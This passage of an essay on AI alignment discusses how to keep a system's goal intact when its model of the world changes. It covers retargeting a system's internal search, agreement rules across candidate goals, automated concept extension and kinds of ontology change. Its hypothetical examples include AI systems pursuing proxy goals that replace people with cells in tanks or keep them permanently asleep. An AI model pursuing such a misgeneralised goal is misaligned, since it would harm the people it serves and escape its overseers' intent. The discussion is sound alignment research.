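Translation would be unnecessary if the system already had a suitable variable. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers find the internal variable that corresponds to the intended goal, find the process the system uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to target the variable. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". It removes the uncertainty about which of several correlated goals training has instilled, because the researchers set the goal themselves.

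The proposal assumes that the intended concept is a natural abstraction and that the system has a search process that can work toward many different goals. If comfort is a natural latent over the right parts of the world, the theorems guarantee, under their assumptions, that the system's variables determine it, but not that any single variable represents it. Wentworth expects that finding the target will often be more like expressing it in the system's own concepts than picking it from a list. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values".

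Rohin Shah doubts that the systems that matter will have such a search process. Computing power is limited, so a system can't compare every possible plan. It might generate ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, in which case most of the work is in generating them. Suppose a hospital system learned to generate staffing plans that raise average comfort, and all ten plans it generates ignore the patient in bed 12 because she is hard to help. Researchers could change how the system chooses among the plans so that her comfort gets proper weight, but none of the ten would help her.

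Wentworth replies that some shortcuts work for many goals in the same environment. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance to estimate roughly how far away any exit is. A general search process could create shortcuts like this for each new goal, and could also call itself to solve smaller problems along the way. Researchers would then need to change only the outermost goal. Wentworth compares this to a person at work who can find housing for 13 people one week and set rules for an online forum the next.

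Other shortcuts don't transfer to a new goal, as another commenter illustrates with Stockfish. Its finely tuned rules for judging whether a move will help it win would be of little use if it had to maximize its peak number of pawns, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Shah accepts that a trained system could have the design Wentworth describes, but expects systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they trained on.

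Recent experiments demonstrate parts of the proposal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained to push boxes onto targets, which represents planned routes for the boxes and appears to refine them by an internal search. The researchers could steer the agent's behavior by intervening while it formed a plan. This supports the idea that search can arise through training. But changing a planned route is different from giving the search a new goal, and the game's boxes and squares already match the scale of the concepts people use to describe it.

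Changing the goal is easier if the designers keep the search separate from the world model. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) gives a planner different targets without retraining the world model it uses. On every task tested, two rounds of search toward an intermediate target succeeded more often than 30 rounds toward the final goal. But the targets are states of the environment, so the study doesn't test whether a search can aim at a concept like comfort.

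Even a successful change may not last. According to *the pointer resolution problem*, a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. A search aimed at that concept may work well until the system learns finer distinctions and the old concept could refer to any of several new ones. The post compares this to an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls. A modern listener can work out that the question is about whether animals matter morally, but nothing in the listener's picture of the world corresponds to "soul".

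The post suggests renewing the target throughout training, for example by making it part of the reward. Wentworth also expects that a system will need repeated retargeting as it trains, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. Repeated retargeting requires people to recognize the intended concept in each new version of the model, where it may be hard to tell apart from neighbouring concepts.

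### Acting only where candidate levels agree

If people can't establish which level is right, a system could keep several candidates. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a convenient notation for them. It describes a person's ontology as a function that gives how much of each feature is present in a course of events. A second function gives each feature a weight for how much the person likes it, and the value of the events is the sum of each feature's amount times its weight. In the town of 100 people, one candidate has a feature for each resident's health, with a weight of 1. Another has a feature for each healthy human cell, with a weight of one 30-trillionth. The two candidates give the same total for anything that can happen in the town during training.

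Settling on one candidate goal is risky. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own method depends on training in situations where the goals diverge. When training cannot distinguish the goals, they suggest that future work should treat the true goal as undecided and encourage behavior that is safe despite that uncertainty.

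A simple rule of this kind allows a change only if it is an improvement under every candidate. Suppose each of the town's 100 residents has a health score of 0.8.

| Change | Sum of health scores | Healthy cells (trillions) | Average health | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 2,400 | 0.8 | |
| everyone's score rises to 0.9 | 90 | 2,700 | 0.9 | yes |
| cells in tanks replace the people | 0 | 4,000 | undefined | no |
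| only 10 people remain, in perfect health | 10 | 300 | 1 | no |
| a child with a score of 0.7 is born | 80.7 | 2,421 | 0.799 | no |
| everyone is in perfect health but never wakes up | 100 | 3,000 | 1 | yes |

The rule blocks both disasters from the earlier example. It also blocks the birth of a child with slightly below-average health, so a system that followed it strictly would forgo many good things. The last row shows a worse failure, in which permanent sleep passes because none of the candidate goals includes being awake. Requiring agreement protects people only if at least one candidate is the intended goal or close enough to it.

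Averaging the candidates would be more dangerous. Suppose the system expresses each quantity as a multiple of its present value, takes the mean of the three and counts an undefined average as zero. Raising everyone's health to 0.9 scores 1.125. The tanks score higher once they hold more than 8,100 trillion cells, which would take up about 730 litres at the earlier estimate. Arbital likewise recommends that a system ask its programmers about an ambiguity instead of optimizing a mixture of the possible answers. It adds that the system must be able to identify its programmers, and a change of ontology could also disturb its concept of them.

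*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a working agent that takes a related approach. The agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which it must discover each game's rules. It infers what kinds of object there are while keeping a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses. Its candidate goals are guesses about what the game rewards, so it can check them by playing. Keeping a human goal intact while the ontology changes is a different task, because an agent has no score it can use to check what people meant.

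### Can the extension of a concept be automated?

The agreement rule resembles a cautious reporter in the diamond vault, one that answers "yes" only when that is safe. The argument against finding such reporters automatically was that repeating any method that reliably goes beyond its examples would eventually settle every case, including those that depend on human values. Being reliable while going beyond the examples is hard, but either is easy alone, because a reporter that always answers "no" never says "yes" wrongly, and one that always answers "yes" can get a new case right.

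Combining two reporters that never wrongly say "yes" gives another with the same property, so the set of solved cases only grows with each round. If researchers can always train another system whose calculations contain what the next reporter needs, the set can stop growing only when it includes every case. The argument's proponents haven't shown that the process would solve every case, but they find even the possibility suspicious.

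One objection to letting the reporter decline unclear cases is that people revise a concept when it no longer serves their purposes, so the reporter would have to know those purposes to recognize where the concept stops applying. Critics reply that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers but later includes questions whose meaning is unclear. They say solving only the clear cases would be less surprising than solving all of them. Another reply is that a set of examples may support only some safe extensions, such as the examples' logical consequences.

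If the list of candidates is fixed, the process ends after one round, because a case on which all the candidates agree can't rule any of them out, so adding it to the training examples changes nothing. The remaining cases go to people. This doesn't refute the argument, because the information about human purposes is now in the list, which somebody had to draw up.

Perfect reliability also matters more when the process repeats. If each of 1,000 rounds has a 0.1 percent chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of at least one is 63 percent, and later rounds would train on the mistake. Even if automatic extension were proved impossible, people could still take the slower route of studying a system's model piece by piece and deciding for themselves how their concepts apply to it.

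### Three kinds of change in grain

The difficulties these proposals face depend on how the old concept relates to the new model. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) distinguishes three kinds of change in grain and argues that each needs its own methods.

The easiest case is plain reduction, where a bridge law connects a category in one model to a category in the other, as in the molecular theory of heat. Under multiple realizability, many different fine-grained states can produce the same coarse one. Two people in pain have different patterns of brain activity, and a chimpanzee in pain differs from both. Pärnpuu says simple bridge laws fail here. But a goal only needs a map from fine-grained states to the coarse one, and such a map can send many fine-grained states to the same coarse state. Building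 this map for pain is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the states that count as pain.

The hardest kind is incommensurability, where the two theories organize the same observations with concepts that have no logical relation to each other. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in giving the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's as an example. That change makes little difference to many goals, since both theories give almost exactly the same momentum for a car. The altruist's question about souls is a clearer case.

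| Proposal | Plain reduction | Multiple realizability | Incommensurability |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal over sensor data | stays defined, but aims at the sensor | stays defined, but aims at the sensor | stays defined, but aims at the sensor |
| de Blanc's map | works in small models | works if the states that count also look and behave alike | still produces a map, which may be meaningless |
| rescuing the utility function | has a clear default | needs a decision about which states count | has to go back to the intuitions behind the concept |
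| redirecting the search | works if the system has a usable variable and a separate search | may need a combination of variables | has nothing to aim at |
| acting on agreement | rarely has to stop | leaves out unusual cases | stops and asks |

Comfort on a hospital ward is probably a case of multiple realizability. An infant, an adult and a patient who can't move may all be comfortable in ways that differ physically and look different on camera. De Blanc's map would tend to group them by appearance and behavior, and a redirected search would depend on whether the system has a variable that covers all three. Under the agreement rule, the system would act for the adult and ask about the others, which is safe only if it can wait for an answer.
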